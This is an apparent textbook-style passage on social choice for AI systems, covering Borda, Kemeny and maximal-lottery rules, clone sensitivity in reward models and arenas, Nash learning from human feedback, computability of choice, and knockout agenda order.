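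Liu and colleagues also question whether margins are the right weights. If every verdict is equally likely to be wrong, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely to be the true one. If the probabilities differ from pair to pair, as in the example, they weight each verdict by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The best ranking is then the one that maximizes the product of the probabilities of all its pairwise comparisons. For the four plans, it is still B, D, A, C. If the comparator judged each pair once, its six verdicts would all agree with this ranking with probability 5.9%, compared with 4.6% for the Slater ranking and 2.5% for the Borda ranking.

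The two weightings can disagree when a verdict is nearly certain. Suppose a ranking must reverse either one verdict with probability 0.99 or two with probability 0.80 each. The total margins are 0.98 and 2 × 0.60 = 1.20, so the Kemeny rule reverses the first. The total log-odds are about 4.6 and 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, so the likelihood is higher if the other two are reversed. That makes sense only if 0.99 is accurate. If the comparator is overconfident on a few pairs, its verdicts on those pairs would have a large influence on the result.

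For one class of comparisons, Liu and colleagues can find the most probable ranking almost as fast as sorting a list. Each candidate i has two numbers, x and y, instead of one score, and the log-odds that i beats j are x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j). If every y is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, but other values allow cycles. To find the ranking, they treat each candidate as an arrow on a plane and sort the arrows by angle, with one extra arrow to mark where the list begins.

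Verdicts from language-model judges come close to fitting this class. Liu and colleagues took verdicts from ten judges on the benchmark Arena-Hard and formed 3,600 sets of comparisons, with seven systems and five questions in each set. A two-number model captured 89.2% of the squared log-odds. On sets with a three-way majority cycle, the method's rankings fell short of the most probable ranking by 44% less than Borda rankings did. This shows that Borda often isn't the best summary of cyclic verdicts by the likelihood standard, but not that people would prefer the systems the new method ranks first.

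### How copies change the winner

Suppose someone adds three exact copies of A to the menu. The comparator picks each copy over another half the time, and each compares with B, C and D just as A does. The new Borda totals are:

| Plan | Four plans | With three copies of A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.55 | 1.55 + 3 × 0.50 = 3.05 |
| B | 2.10 | 2.10 + 3 × 0.40 = 3.30 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 + 3 × 0.35 = 2.05 |
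| D | 1.35 | 1.35 + 3 × 0.70 = 3.45 |

D now wins, although no comparison has changed. Each copy of A gives D another opponent that it beats easily. D starts 0.75 behind B and gains 0.30 on B with each copy, so it needs at least three copies to win. Bradley–Terry scores change in the same way, since they follow the Borda order.

The Slater and Kemeny rules also switch to D. Ranking D below the four versions of A now reverses four verdicts instead of one, while the ranking D, A and its copies, B, C reverses only B over D and C over D. The margins it reverses total 0.70, compared with 0.90 for keeping B first and D second. Ranked pairs still chooses B, because it processes the margins one at a time and a copy doesn't make any margin larger.

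This problem matters in practice because language models often produce the same answer in different words. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few meanings and styles. Samples from one cluster differ in phrasing, length or the order of the explanation. Sampling and filtering, not people's preferences, determine how many versions of an answer become candidates. An agent that drafts seven plans and happens to write four versions of A would choose D under the Borda rule, even though it has no more ideas than an agent with four drafts.

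Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard Bradley–Terry fitting is not robust to near-copies, and they propose a weighted version that is. They represent responses as points in a space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other response, and each comparison is weighted by the product of its two responses' weights. If A and its three copies share the weight that A had alone, the ranking returns to B, A, D, C.

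Near-copies can split their weight unevenly and slightly reduce the weights of other responses. In one example, Procaccia and colleagues place three responses at corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They add a fourth right next to one of the heavier responses. The old response drops to 0.025 and the new one gets 0.395, for a total of 0.42. The other two lose 0.035 and 0.01. The effect on them shrinks as the distance between the near-copies decreases.

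Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward until the researchers added near-copies, after which those about art did. With weighted fitting, adding the near-copies hardly changed the rewards. The researchers say they designed the test to show the problem and that it isn't evidence of how common the problem is. The method also needs a measure of similarity, and a poor one could treat two answers as copies when they differ in one crucial fact.

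Entering exact copies of a language model in a ranking can raise the chance that one of them comes first. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, study Arena, a website that ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes perfectly, so with unlimited votes copies wouldn't affect the order of the other models. But with a limited number of votes, each copy's score is partly random, so each copy is another chance to come first. This matters because the leading models are closely matched. When they wrote, the top model beat the one in twentieth place only 58% of the time.

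To fix this, they ask each company to rank its own models. If the fitted scores disagree with that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest score among them, so a lucky copy no longer helps. They prove that the most a company can gain from submitting copies shrinks at least as fast as 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. The weighting of Procaccia and colleagues does not solve this problem, because their guarantee assumes that the observed win rates are accurate. When an agent compares its own drafts only once or twice, a draft can also win by luck, and more comparisons would reduce that risk.

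### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more candidates can meet four conditions together. It must return a complete and transitive ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings. It must put X above Y whenever every individual does. Its ranking of X and Y must depend only on how the individuals rank those two. And it must not follow any one individual's strict preferences regardless of what the others prefer.

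The individuals can be principles as well as people. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters. A comparator that combines rankings from several criteria automatically meets the third condition if it uses only how each criterion orders the two plans being compared. If it also prefers any plan that every criterion ranks higher, and must handle every combination of rankings, it either violates transitivity in some cases or always follows one criterion. The previous section's comparator for cost, safety and speed cycles if it uses majority vote, and always follows cost if it compares cost first.

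The theorem doesn't apply if the criteria produce scores on a common scale. A designer can then add the scores with fixed weights and always get a ranking. It also doesn't apply if the criteria can only produce combinations of rankings that don't lead to a cycle. The Borda rule avoids the difficulty by giving up the third condition, so other candidates can affect the order of two plans, as the copies of A did.

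### Reward models as voting rules

Developers who train a language model on human comparisons usually fit its reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. If annotators disagree because they have different values, fitting the model also combines their votes. With enough data and no restriction on the scores, it produces a Borda ranking, whether or not the developers intended that.

Training can then magnify small differences in reward, even though developers typically penalize the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × reward), where a larger β means stronger optimization. For the four plans, with β at 5, the reward gap of 0.59 between B and A multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by about 20. Yet the comparator prefers A to B in 60%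 of runs. A system that draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward would choose B whenever both were drawn.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose one annotator's reward for X exceeds the reward for Y by 50, while another's favours Y by 1. If both choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, X wins about 63% of the time. X would win just as often if both annotators preferred it by 0.55, although its average advantage would then be 0.55 instead of 24.5. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can reliably recover a population's average rewards from such data, however many comparisons it has. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each annotator can be enough under some further assumptions, because each annotator's pair shows which preferences occur together.

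In practice, a reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one response's score changes others as well. The resulting ranking can violate even unanimity, which Borda always satisfies. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley–Terry fitting can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers to it. They prove the same for a wide range of other loss functions.

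An example from Hollender and Kraiczy, with specific numbers filled in, shows how this happens. One annotator values a response by adding half its first feature to its second. Response X has features (1, 0), Y has (0, 0) and Z has (−0.1, 0.1). Their values are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the annotator ranks them X, Z, Y. The reward model's two weights must have squares that add to 1. Since X differs from the others mostly in the first feature, putting almost all the weight there fits those two comparisons well. The best weights are about 0.998 and 0.06, which give Z a negative score and rank it below Y, which scores 0.

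With several annotators, the limit on the weights is unnecessary. Large weights produce large gaps in reward, which raise the loss on pairs where annotators disagree. Fitting therefore keeps the weights small and uses them mainly where they reduce the loss most, which may not be where everyone agrees.

Unanimity can fail even with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width. These are worst-case results, with candidates placed to cause the failure, so they do not show how often real reward models fail. Unanimity is also rare among many annotators, but it is more common among a few written principles, and a response that is worse on all of them should not get a higher reward.

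Developers can change either the data or the rule. Hollender and Kraiczy restore unanimity for weighted sums of features, under some assumptions, when comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the compared responses are equally far apart. Ge and colleagues instead modify the Copeland rule. Their rule allows only rankings that some weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Within those limits, it puts the candidate with the most pairwise wins first, then fills second place the same way, and so on. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports another method for weighted sums that violated unanimity and majority rankings less often than Bradley–Terry fitting.

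The same restriction is very useful because it lets a reward model score responses that nobody has compared. Developers need this, since a language model in training constantly produces new text. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model must also generalize to new prompts and to people who were not among the annotators. Scoring also requires fewer evaluations, since 1,000 new drafts need only 1,000 scores but form 499,500 pairs to compare.

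Scores make choices consistent across menus. This advantage is more distinctive than generalizing to new pairs, which a language model acting as a comparator can also do. Once training ends, a reward model gives a response the same score whatever else is available. An agent that picks the highest score therefore satisfies contraction consistency, and copies that arrive later cannot make it switch from B to D. But copies in the training data can still influence the scores, and if the original comparisons form a cycle, the scores must contradict at least one of them. A developer who doesn't accept that can train a language model directly against the pairwise preferences, without fitting scores.

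## Rules that choose by lottery

If a rule returns a set, the designer still has to break the tie, and if it returns a ranking, it has to overrule some verdicts in a cycle. An agent can avoid both problems by drawing its plan at random, with probabilities calculated from the margins. *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons* (Brandt, 2022) traces the idea to a 1965 paper by Germain Kreweras. Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984 under the name "maximal lotteries", and machine-learning researchers later rediscovered them as "von Neumann winners".

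### A game played with margins

Suppose two players each name a plan without knowing what the other will name. The first player's payoff is the margin of her plan over his, and he loses whatever she gains. These are her payoffs in the four-plan example:

| She names | He names A | He names B | He names C | He names D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| **B** | −0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
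| **C** | −0.30 | −0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **D** | 0.40 | −0.60 | −0.10 | 0 |

If she always names the same plan, he can name one that beats it, so she does better by drawing her plan at random. Her average result against each of his plans is the average of that plan's column, weighted by her probabilities. A lottery is maximal if this average is at least zero in every column. No other lottery can beat it on average, because the result against a lottery is an average of the results against single plans.

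A maximal lottery always exists because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let v be the highest average payoff she can guarantee herself whatever he does. By the theorem, v is also the lowest average to which he can hold her. The game is symmetric, so the most he can guarantee himself is also v, which means he can hold her to −v and no lower. Therefore v equals −v, so v is zero.

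A computer finds the lottery by solving a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. If a, b, c and d are the probabilities of the four plans, the program looks for the largest v that satisfies:

- against A: −0.20b − 0.30c + 0.40d ≥ v
- against B: 0.20a − 0.80c − 0.60d ≥ v
- against C: 0.30a + 0.80b − 0.10d ≥ v
- against D: −0.40a + 0.60b + 0.10c ≥ v
- a + b + c + d = 1, with none of them negative.

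This example is small enough to solve by hand. B does better than C in every column of the table, so moving probability from C to B would improve any lottery against every plan. A maximal lottery leaves no room for such an improvement, because it would then guarantee more than zero. So C gets no weight. The other three probabilities have to balance one another, which gives A 1/2, B 1/3 and D 1/6:

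| Opposing plan | Average margin of the lottery |
|---|---|
| A | 1/3 × (−0.20) + 1/6 × 0.40 = 0 |
| B | 1/2 × 0.20 + 1/6 × (−0.60) = 0 |
| D | 1/2 × (−0.40) + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0 |
| C | 1/2 × 0.30 + 1/3 × 0.80 + 1/6 × (−0.10) = 0.40 |

The maximal lottery is almost always unique. Two plans that tie exactly are an exception, because any mixture of them is maximal.

Brandt also describes a way to approximate the lottery without solving a linear program. An agent could keep a large pool of plans, repeatedly compare two at random and replace the loser with a copy of the winner. Occasionally it would also replace a random member of the pool with a random plan, so that no plan disappears permanently. After enough rounds, the shares in the pool are very likely to be close to a maximal lottery. Brandt simulated 300,000 rounds with a pool of 3,000 and three alternatives in a cycle, whose maximal lottery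 gives them probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The pool started with copies of only one alternative, yet its average composition approached those shares.

### Why A is likelier than the Borda winner

B has the highest Borda score, but the lottery picks A more often than B. B's wide margin over C only partly explains its lead in Borda score, since B still scores highest when C is removed.

In a cycle of three, each plan's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B beats D by 0.60, D beats A by 0.40, and A beats B by 0.20, so the lottery chooses A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3, and D with 1/6. A loses only to D, which is a poor plan for an opponent to name because it loses badly to B. A's loss to D therefore matters less than B's loss to A. Unlike a Borda score, which counts every rival equally, the lottery counts a rival only to the extent that a good opponent would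 name it.

Under this rule, improving a plan can make it less likely to be chosen. If B beat D with probability 0.90 instead of 0.80, the weights would become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. B's probability would fall from 33% to 29%, and A's would rise. Brandt lists a weaker guarantee, that a plan which does better against a rival never becomes less likely relative to that rival. That holds here, since B stays twice as likely as D. A designer who expects an improved plan to become more likely overall should not rely on this rule.

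If the agent keeps only the verdicts, every margin becomes 1 or −1 and the three plans get 1/3 each. The candidates with positive probability in this version make up the bipartisan set, here {A, B, D}. Unlike the uncovered set and the Banks set, it stays the same when rejected candidates are removed. It is also quick to compute, unlike the tournament equilibrium set.

A designer can also transform the margins before solving the game. Cubing them, for example, gives A a 75% chance, B 22% and D 3%. Fishburn's original definition allowed such transformations, so the designer needs a reason to use the plain margins.

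### Condorcet winners, copies and pooled comparisons

A Condorcet winner gets probability 1, so the agent always takes A from the menu {A, B, C}, although the Borda rule picks B. The probabilities are therefore not shares of support. The agent also always takes A from {A, B}, whereas following the preference of a randomly drawn judge would give A only 60% of the time.

Adding copies of a candidate doesn't change the other candidates' probabilities. With three extra copies of A, the four versions of A share the probability of 1/2 that A had alone, while B keeps 1/3 and D keeps 1/6. The lottery's average margin against B is still 1/2 × 0.20 − 1/6 × 0.60 = 0, however the versions divide their share. Under the Borda rule, adding the same copies made D the winner. But the designer has to let the agent choose at random with these probabilities. If the agent instead takes the most likely candidate,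 and each version of A has 1/8, it takes B.

Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can still affect the lottery, however close it is to the original. Suppose a new version of A beats the original with probability 0.51 and has the same results against every other candidate. The new version takes all of A's 1/2 share, and the original gets nothing. B and D keep their shares, and the change matters little to a user who sees the two versions of A as the same plan.

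Maximal lotteries also have a property called population consistency. If a lottery is maximal for each of two groups of annotators, it is still maximal when a developer pools their data. Its average margin against each plan in the pooled data is an average of the two groups' margins, which are both at least zero. The Borda rule has this property but is sensitive to copies, while ranked pairs is not sensitive to copies but lacks population consistency.

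Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that no rule without randomization that settles almost every vote can satisfy both population consistency and indifference to copies. They also prove that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies population consistency and a stronger condition on copies, composition consistency. Under this condition, a group of similar candidates gets the same total probability of winning that one of them would get without the others, and they divide it as they would if they were the only candidates. Cubing the margins violates population consistency, so the theorem is a reason to use the margins unchanged.

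The original proof describes a vote only by the fraction of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the proof to any finite number of voters and shows that it needs an unlimited supply of possible candidates. If only five candidates could ever exist, another rule would meet the same conditions but sometimes also select lotteries that are not maximal. Requiring an unlimited supply seems harmless for an agent that can always write another draft.

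The theorem applies to voters with transitive rankings, and no such voters could produce the four-plan table. Brandl and colleagues note that maximal lotteries keep both properties when individual preferences are intransitive. The designer of the four-plan agent can therefore rely on the properties, although the theorem doesn't show that maximal lotteries are the only rule with them in this case.

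Lotteries also satisfy a form of contraction consistency. If a lottery is maximal on one menu, it remains maximal on any smaller menu that still contains every plan it might draw. Removing C therefore changes nothing. Removing B as well changes the lottery, because B was one of the plans it might draw. With only A and D left, the agent takes D for certain. Someone who prefers A to D can therefore still gain by proposing B, which raises A's probability from zero to 1/2.

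### Fishburn's theory of cyclic preferences

So far the lottery has been a rule for combining comparisons. Fishburn also developed a theory in which it is what the agent prefers. Ordinary expected utility gives each outcome a number. Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility instead gives each pair of outcomes a number, φ(x, y), which is positive if the agent prefers x to y. Swapping the two outcomes reverses the sign, which is what "skew-symmetric" means. For two lotteries p and q, the theory averages over all pairs of results:

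φ(p, q) = sum over all x and y of p(x) × q(y) × φ(x, y).

The agent prefers p to q if this is positive. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y) for some utility function u. The values around any cycle then add up to zero, because each utility is added once and subtracted once. If the four-plan agent uses its margins as φ, the values for A over B, B over D and D over A add up to 1.20, so no utility function can produce them.

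An agent of this kind can still have a best lottery even if it prefers A to B, B to D and D to A when each plan is a sure outcome. This follows from the minimax theorem, with φ as the payoff. For the four-plan agent, the best lottery again has probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Before the draw, the agent has no reason to pay for a different plan or lottery, so nobody can start a money pump.

The theory also connects individual preferences with votes. According to Brandl and colleagues, if each voter's φ is 1 when she prefers the first candidate and −1 when she prefers the second, the maximal lotteries are those that maximize the voters' total welfare. These values treat every preference as equally strong, so a voter who barely prefers A counts as much as one who strongly prefers A.

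### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model already chooses by lottery, since it draws each response from a probability distribution. Nash learning from human feedback trains the model to produce responses that win comparisons rather than ones that earn a high reward. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

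The method needs a preference model, which estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another. The language model plays against opponents derived from its own successive versions. Both write responses to the same prompt, the preference model compares them, and training makes the language model more likely to write responses that win. Halpern and colleagues describe the goal as the policy (the language model's way of responding to prompts) with the best result against its worst opponent:

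π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′).

P(π over π′) is the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. For one prompt with a finite list of responses, the solution is the maximal lottery. For open-ended text, no such list exists, so training can only approach the equilibrium.

In practice, developers penalize both players for moving away from a base model. Each player's penalty is a constant τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the player's distribution differs from the base model's. With this penalty, the equilibrium is always unique, but it is no longer the maximal lottery. At equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the base model times e^(w/τ), where w is the response's chance of beating one drawn from the trained model.

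The penalty can change which plan is most likely. If the base model writes each of the four plans equally often and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium gives B about 43% and A about 36%, and even C keeps nearly 4%. A strong penalty keeps the opponent close to the base model, so a plan gains probability mainly by beating what the base model usually writes. A Borda score measures how well a plan does this when the base probabilities are equal. Whether self-play training moves a model away from the Borda winner therefore also depends on the size of τ.

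Halpern and colleagues also report guarantees about how much people value the responses. The guarantees assume that each annotator's reward for a response lies between 0 and 1 and that she chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with her rewards multiplied by a number η. The higher η is, the more reliably she picks the response she values more. The guarantees limit distortion, which is the highest average reward any policy could achieve divided by the trained policy's average reward, in the worst case that fits the data.

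Without a penalty, the worst-case distortion of Nash learning is at most about η/2 when η is large. No method can guarantee less if each annotator makes only one comparison. For ordinary Bradley–Terry reward learning, the worst case is at least about η, and the best known upper bound grows with η². The guarantee gets weaker as annotators become more reliable because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they prefer one response. With η at 20, even the best method guarantees only about a tenth of the highest possible average reward. These worst-case results don't show that Nash learning does better on ordinary data.

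With the penalty, the guarantee for Nash learning holds only against policies that stay at least as close to the base model as the trained model does. If the base model rarely writes good responses, even the best of these policies may be poor.

### A separate lottery for each prompt

One lottery for all prompts can hide differences between them. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, pooled preferences over coding problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and found that GPT-5 was the Condorcet winner, but on some individual problems the maximal lottery gave it zero probability. Their method, NashEval, predicts a lottery over AI models for each prompt and treats every model with positive probability as a winner.

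People compare only a few models on any one prompt, so most of the margins are missing. NashEval first predicts the margins from other prompts. It then corrects these predictions using their errors on the comparisons people made, giving more weight to comparisons that were unlikely to be in the data. In a second stage, it trains a model to map each prompt directly to a lottery. The training minimizes the best opponent's advantage over the lottery, which is zero for a maximal lottery. A small penalty on uneven lotteries makes the solution unique.

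On simulated data with three or five voters, NashEval came closer to the true lotteries than the Bradley–Terry methods or the methods that use one result for all prompts did. With a single voter, whose preferences were transitive, it did about as well as corrected Bradley–Terry fitting, as one would expect.

Ma and colleagues then tested it on ten language models, using 8,742 prompts from the RouterBench benchmark, and on five simulated driving agents in 256 settings. Three artificial judges with transitive preferences supplied the comparisons. In the table, the opponent's advantage is an average margin, and lower is better. Overlap is an F1 score, which is 1 when the predicted and true sets of winners match.

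| Method | Opponent's advantage, language models | Overlap, language models | Opponent's advantage, driving | Overlap, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.300 | 0.066 | 0.708 |
| NashEval without the correction | 0.398 | 0.287 | 0.068 | 0.713 |
| Bradley–Terry with a correction | 0.395 | 0.274 | 0.099 | 0.525 |
| Bradley–Terry without a correction | 0.401 | 0.270 | 0.232 | 0.438 |
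| One maximal lottery for all prompts | 0.423 | 0.246 | 0.105 | 0.505 |

For the driving agents, allowing cycles made a clear difference, but the correction had almost no effect. For the language models, every method was far from a maximal lottery, and NashEval's lead was small. Ma and colleagues write that NashEval also beat every other method in direct contests, but in their figures uncorrected Bradley–Terry fitting beat it on RouterBench by an average margin of 0.014.

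NashEval was also applied to 17,480 human comparisons of 15 models from LM Arena. It gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro for ordinary English prompts and to DeepSeek R1 for English coding prompts. A lottery calculated directly from the votes on those coding prompts gave DeepSeek R1 71.4%. Nobody knows the true margins for these prompts, so we can't tell which lottery is more accurate.

### Objections to drawing at random

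The agent still carries out a single plan, and in a cycle another plan always beats it. The lottery selects A half the time, although the comparator prefers D to A in 70% of runs. An agent that reconsiders after the draw will pay to switch to D, and the money pump can start again. To prevent this, the agent has to commit to the result before the draw. It can truthfully tell the user that no other way of choosing would beat its lottery on average, but this justifies only the method and gives the user no reason to prefer A to D.

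Randomizing is hardest to defend for a single irreversible act. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election, and that people who dislike risk may want a sure outcome when a choice won't be repeated. They find it more suitable for coworkers who decide every day where to have lunch. They reply that maximal lotteries randomize only when there is no Condorcet winner, and that even then they usually choose among only a few candidates. In simulated votes with up to 30 candidates, the lottery gave positive probability to fewer than four on average. The probabilities can also serve as shares of a budget. An agent that can develop several plans side by side could spend half its budget on A, a third on B and a sixth on D.

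Even with these replies, it is unclear what a draw achieves when the agent can't repeat or divide the choice. In the game, random play protects a player from an opponent who would exploit a predictable choice, but an agent deciding how to migrate a company's database usually has no such opponent. Fairness can justify a draw when the margins come from people's votes. In Condorcet's example with three voters, a draw gives each voter her favourite a third of the time. But when the margins come from a single comparator whose output varies, a draw doesn't treat anyone more fairly. For an act that nobody can undo, it seems better to show a person the three plans and ask her to choose.

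Another objection is that small errors in the margins can change the lottery. The effect is usually modest. If D beat A with probability 0.75 instead of 0.70, A's weight would fall from 50% to 46% and B's would rise from 33% to 38%. But the change is abrupt when a margin crosses zero. If the probability that A beats B dropped from 0.51 to 0.49, B would become the Condorcet winner and its weight would jump from 39% to 100%.

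An agent that keeps its old lottery after such a jump loses little by the comparator's own standard. If the probability has dropped to 0.49, for example, B beats the old lottery by an average margin of only about 0.02. The user may still care a great deal which plan the agent carries out, because plans separated by a narrow margin can have different consequences.

Penalizing uneven lotteries makes the weights more stable. Ma and colleagues prove that the lottery then changes at most in proportion to the change in the margins, and that a stronger penalty tightens this limit. In their simulations, a penalty of up to 0.01 had no significant effect on accuracy, but at that strength the limit is too loose to rule out B's jump from 39% to 100%. A designer can check for such jumps by recalculating the lottery with each margin shifted by its likely error.

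## How many comparisons a selection needs and how their order matters

The rules in the previous sections start from a full table of comparisons. An agent may not have one, because each comparison takes time and money, and some choices are impossible to compute no matter how long the agent works.

### When an agent can compute its choice

If the menu is finite and the comparator always finishes, the agent can compare every pair, store the results and apply any of the rules. A computer can carry out even the slowest rule by trying every ranking or every group of candidates, but the computing time for some rules, such as the Kemeny rule and the tournament equilibrium set, grows very quickly with the size of the menu.

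Some comparators don't always finish. A comparator that simulates two plans may run forever if either contains an endless loop, so the designer has to set a time limit and accept some missing comparisons. One that calculates two values to more and more decimal places until they differ will never stop if they are equal. The designer can have it declare a tie once the gap is small enough, but then indifference may not be transitive, as with the cups of coffee.

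With infinitely many possible candidates, choosing can be impossible even when every comparison is easy. Suppose the candidates are whole numbers, and the agent prefers any other number to 0. It receives each menu as a program that checks whether a given number is on it. Take any computer program P, and define a menu that always contains 0 and also contains n if P stops after exactly n steps. Running P for n steps shows whether n is on the menu. The menu has at most two candidates, but the agent must know whether P ever stops to choose correctly. An algorithm that always chose correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

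In *Recursive Rational Choice*, a study of consumer choice, Alain Lewis distinguishes a computable representation of rational choice from a computable realization of it, meaning a procedure that actually makes the choices. He shows that in his setting the choice problem is recursively unsolvable, so no algorithm can make all the choices that the theory prescribes. He returned to the question in *On effectively computable realizations of choice functions* (1985). The result does not affect an agent that receives its menu as a finite list, since the agent can read which candidates are there.

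Whether a computable preference has a computable utility function depends on the assumptions. Gérard Debreu's theorem gives conditions under which a preference has a utility function, but Bridges and Richman (1991) published a counterexample to the version in which everything must be computable. In *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, Richter and Wong prove that preferences that meet their conditions have computable utility functions. The difficulty disappears with finitely many outcomes because, as Lopez-Wild notes in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, it's then possible to write down a suitable utility function explicitly.

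A computable utility function may not give a computable choice. If it has two separate peaks of nearly the same height, an algorithm that calculates both to more and more digits may never determine which is higher. In *Computable Demand*, Richter and Wong (2000) avoid this by assuming a form of quasiconcavity, roughly that a mixture of two baskets of goods is never worse than the worse of the two. They give algorithms for computing what a consumer with such a utility function buys, and show that some other algorithms can't exist.

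Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) gives a simple preference with no computable utility function. An agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. It can press the button on any day, and waiting doesn't reduce the utility. A program that calculates the utility of a complete history has to search for the day the agent presses the button, and the search never ends if there is no such day.

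A comparator for complete histories would have the same problem, so asking for comparisons instead of scores doesn't help here. Demski instead has the agent evaluate events, such as "I wait today". If the agent assigns probability p to eventually pressing the button, waiting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. Pressing now is worth 10, so the agent presses unless it is certain that it will do so later. Demski acknowledges that when waiting has a real benefit, such an agent could put off pressing forever while always expecting to do it eventually.

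In a review of the essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions and argues that researchers should first understand computable ones better. She also objects that the essay does not explain what language the agent uses to describe events or how observations change its evaluations. For an agent that chooses among a few drafts, the main lesson of the example is that the comparator should compare the likely consequences of each plan, which it can estimate in a limited time, rather than everything that will ever follow.

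### Counting comparisons

Comparing every pair in a menu of n candidates takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. A knockout, in which the loser of each comparison drops out, takes only n − 1, because each comparison removes one candidate and all but one must be removed.

If the menu has a Condorcet winner, any knockout finds it, since it never loses. But every knockout produces some winner, so the agent still has to check whether that candidate would also have beaten the opponents it didn't meet. It can keep the number of checks low by choosing the right bracket. Let k be log₂ n, rounded down. The agent first holds just enough matches to reduce the field to 2ᵏ candidates, and then pairs all the remaining candidates in each round. The final winner has won at least k matches, so at most n − 1 − k opponents are left to check. The total is at most

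(n − 1) + (n − 1 − k) = 2n − k − 2.

| Candidates | All pairs | Knockout | Find or rule out a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 | 26 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 192 |

Suppose that, of the four plans, A beats B and C beats D. A then beats C but loses to D, its only remaining opponent. After these four comparisons, the agent knows that no plan beats all the others, because each has lost once. It does not yet know which plans the Copeland rule or a maximal lottery would pick, because B hasn't been compared with C or D.

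### How the order decides the winner

A balanced knockout among the four plans has three possible brackets:

| First round | Winners | Final |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | A and C | A beats C |
| A–C and B–D | A and B | A beats B |
| A–D and B–C | D and B | B beats D |

So A wins two brackets and B wins one, even though the comparator gives the same verdicts each time. C and D can't win, because a winner needs two victories and each beats only one other plan.

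The order matters even more if the plans enter one at a time and each new plan faces the current winner. Then any of the four can win:

- D, C, B, A: each new plan beats the one before it, and A wins.
- A, D, C, B: B wins in the same way.
- B, A, D, C: C wins.
- C, B, A, D: D wins.

These orders all follow the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but start at different points. If the agent shuffles the plans at random, A wins in 10 of the 24 possible orders, B and D in 6 each, and C in 2. C can therefore win even if B is cheaper, safer and faster than C, as in the earlier example with three criteria.

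A candidate can win under some order of entry exactly when it belongs to the top cycle. Every winner belongs to it because each candidate that drops out loses either to the final winner or to a candidate that drops out later, so a chain of wins leads from the final winner to every other candidate. Conversely, for any member of the top cycle, all the other candidates can be lined up behind it so that each candidate beats the next. If the candidates enter in the reverse of this order, each newcomer wins, and the chosen member wins overall because it enters last.

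Whoever sets the order can therefore make any member of the top cycle win if they know the verdicts in advance. Even if they don't, they have a lot of influence. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) studies a committee that ranks candidates by voting on pairs in an order set by its chair, who knows nothing about how the members will vote. If x has beaten y and y has beaten z, the committee counts x as above z without another vote.

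A good strategy for the chair is to start with her two least favourite candidates and let the winner face the next least favourite, until her favourite enters last. The final winner takes first place, and she repeats the process for second place and so on. Curello and Sinander prove that no other order would have produced a ranking unambiguously closer to her own, whatever the verdicts. They assume that earlier votes don't affect the answer on a pair. They also apply the result to an adviser who manipulates a leader with inconsistent preferences by choosing which comparisons to ask for. Software that queues an agent's drafts is in a similar position.

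The word "unambiguously" matters here. Suppose the person who orders the four plans prefers C, A, B, D, from best to worst. She enters them as D, B, A, C, and A wins. If she had known the verdicts, she could have made C win by entering them as B, A, D, C. But the full ranking would then be C, D, A, B, so she would get her favourite plan first at the expense of having her least favourite second. If the agent will carry out only the winning plan, she cares only about first place, and knowing the verdicts does help her.

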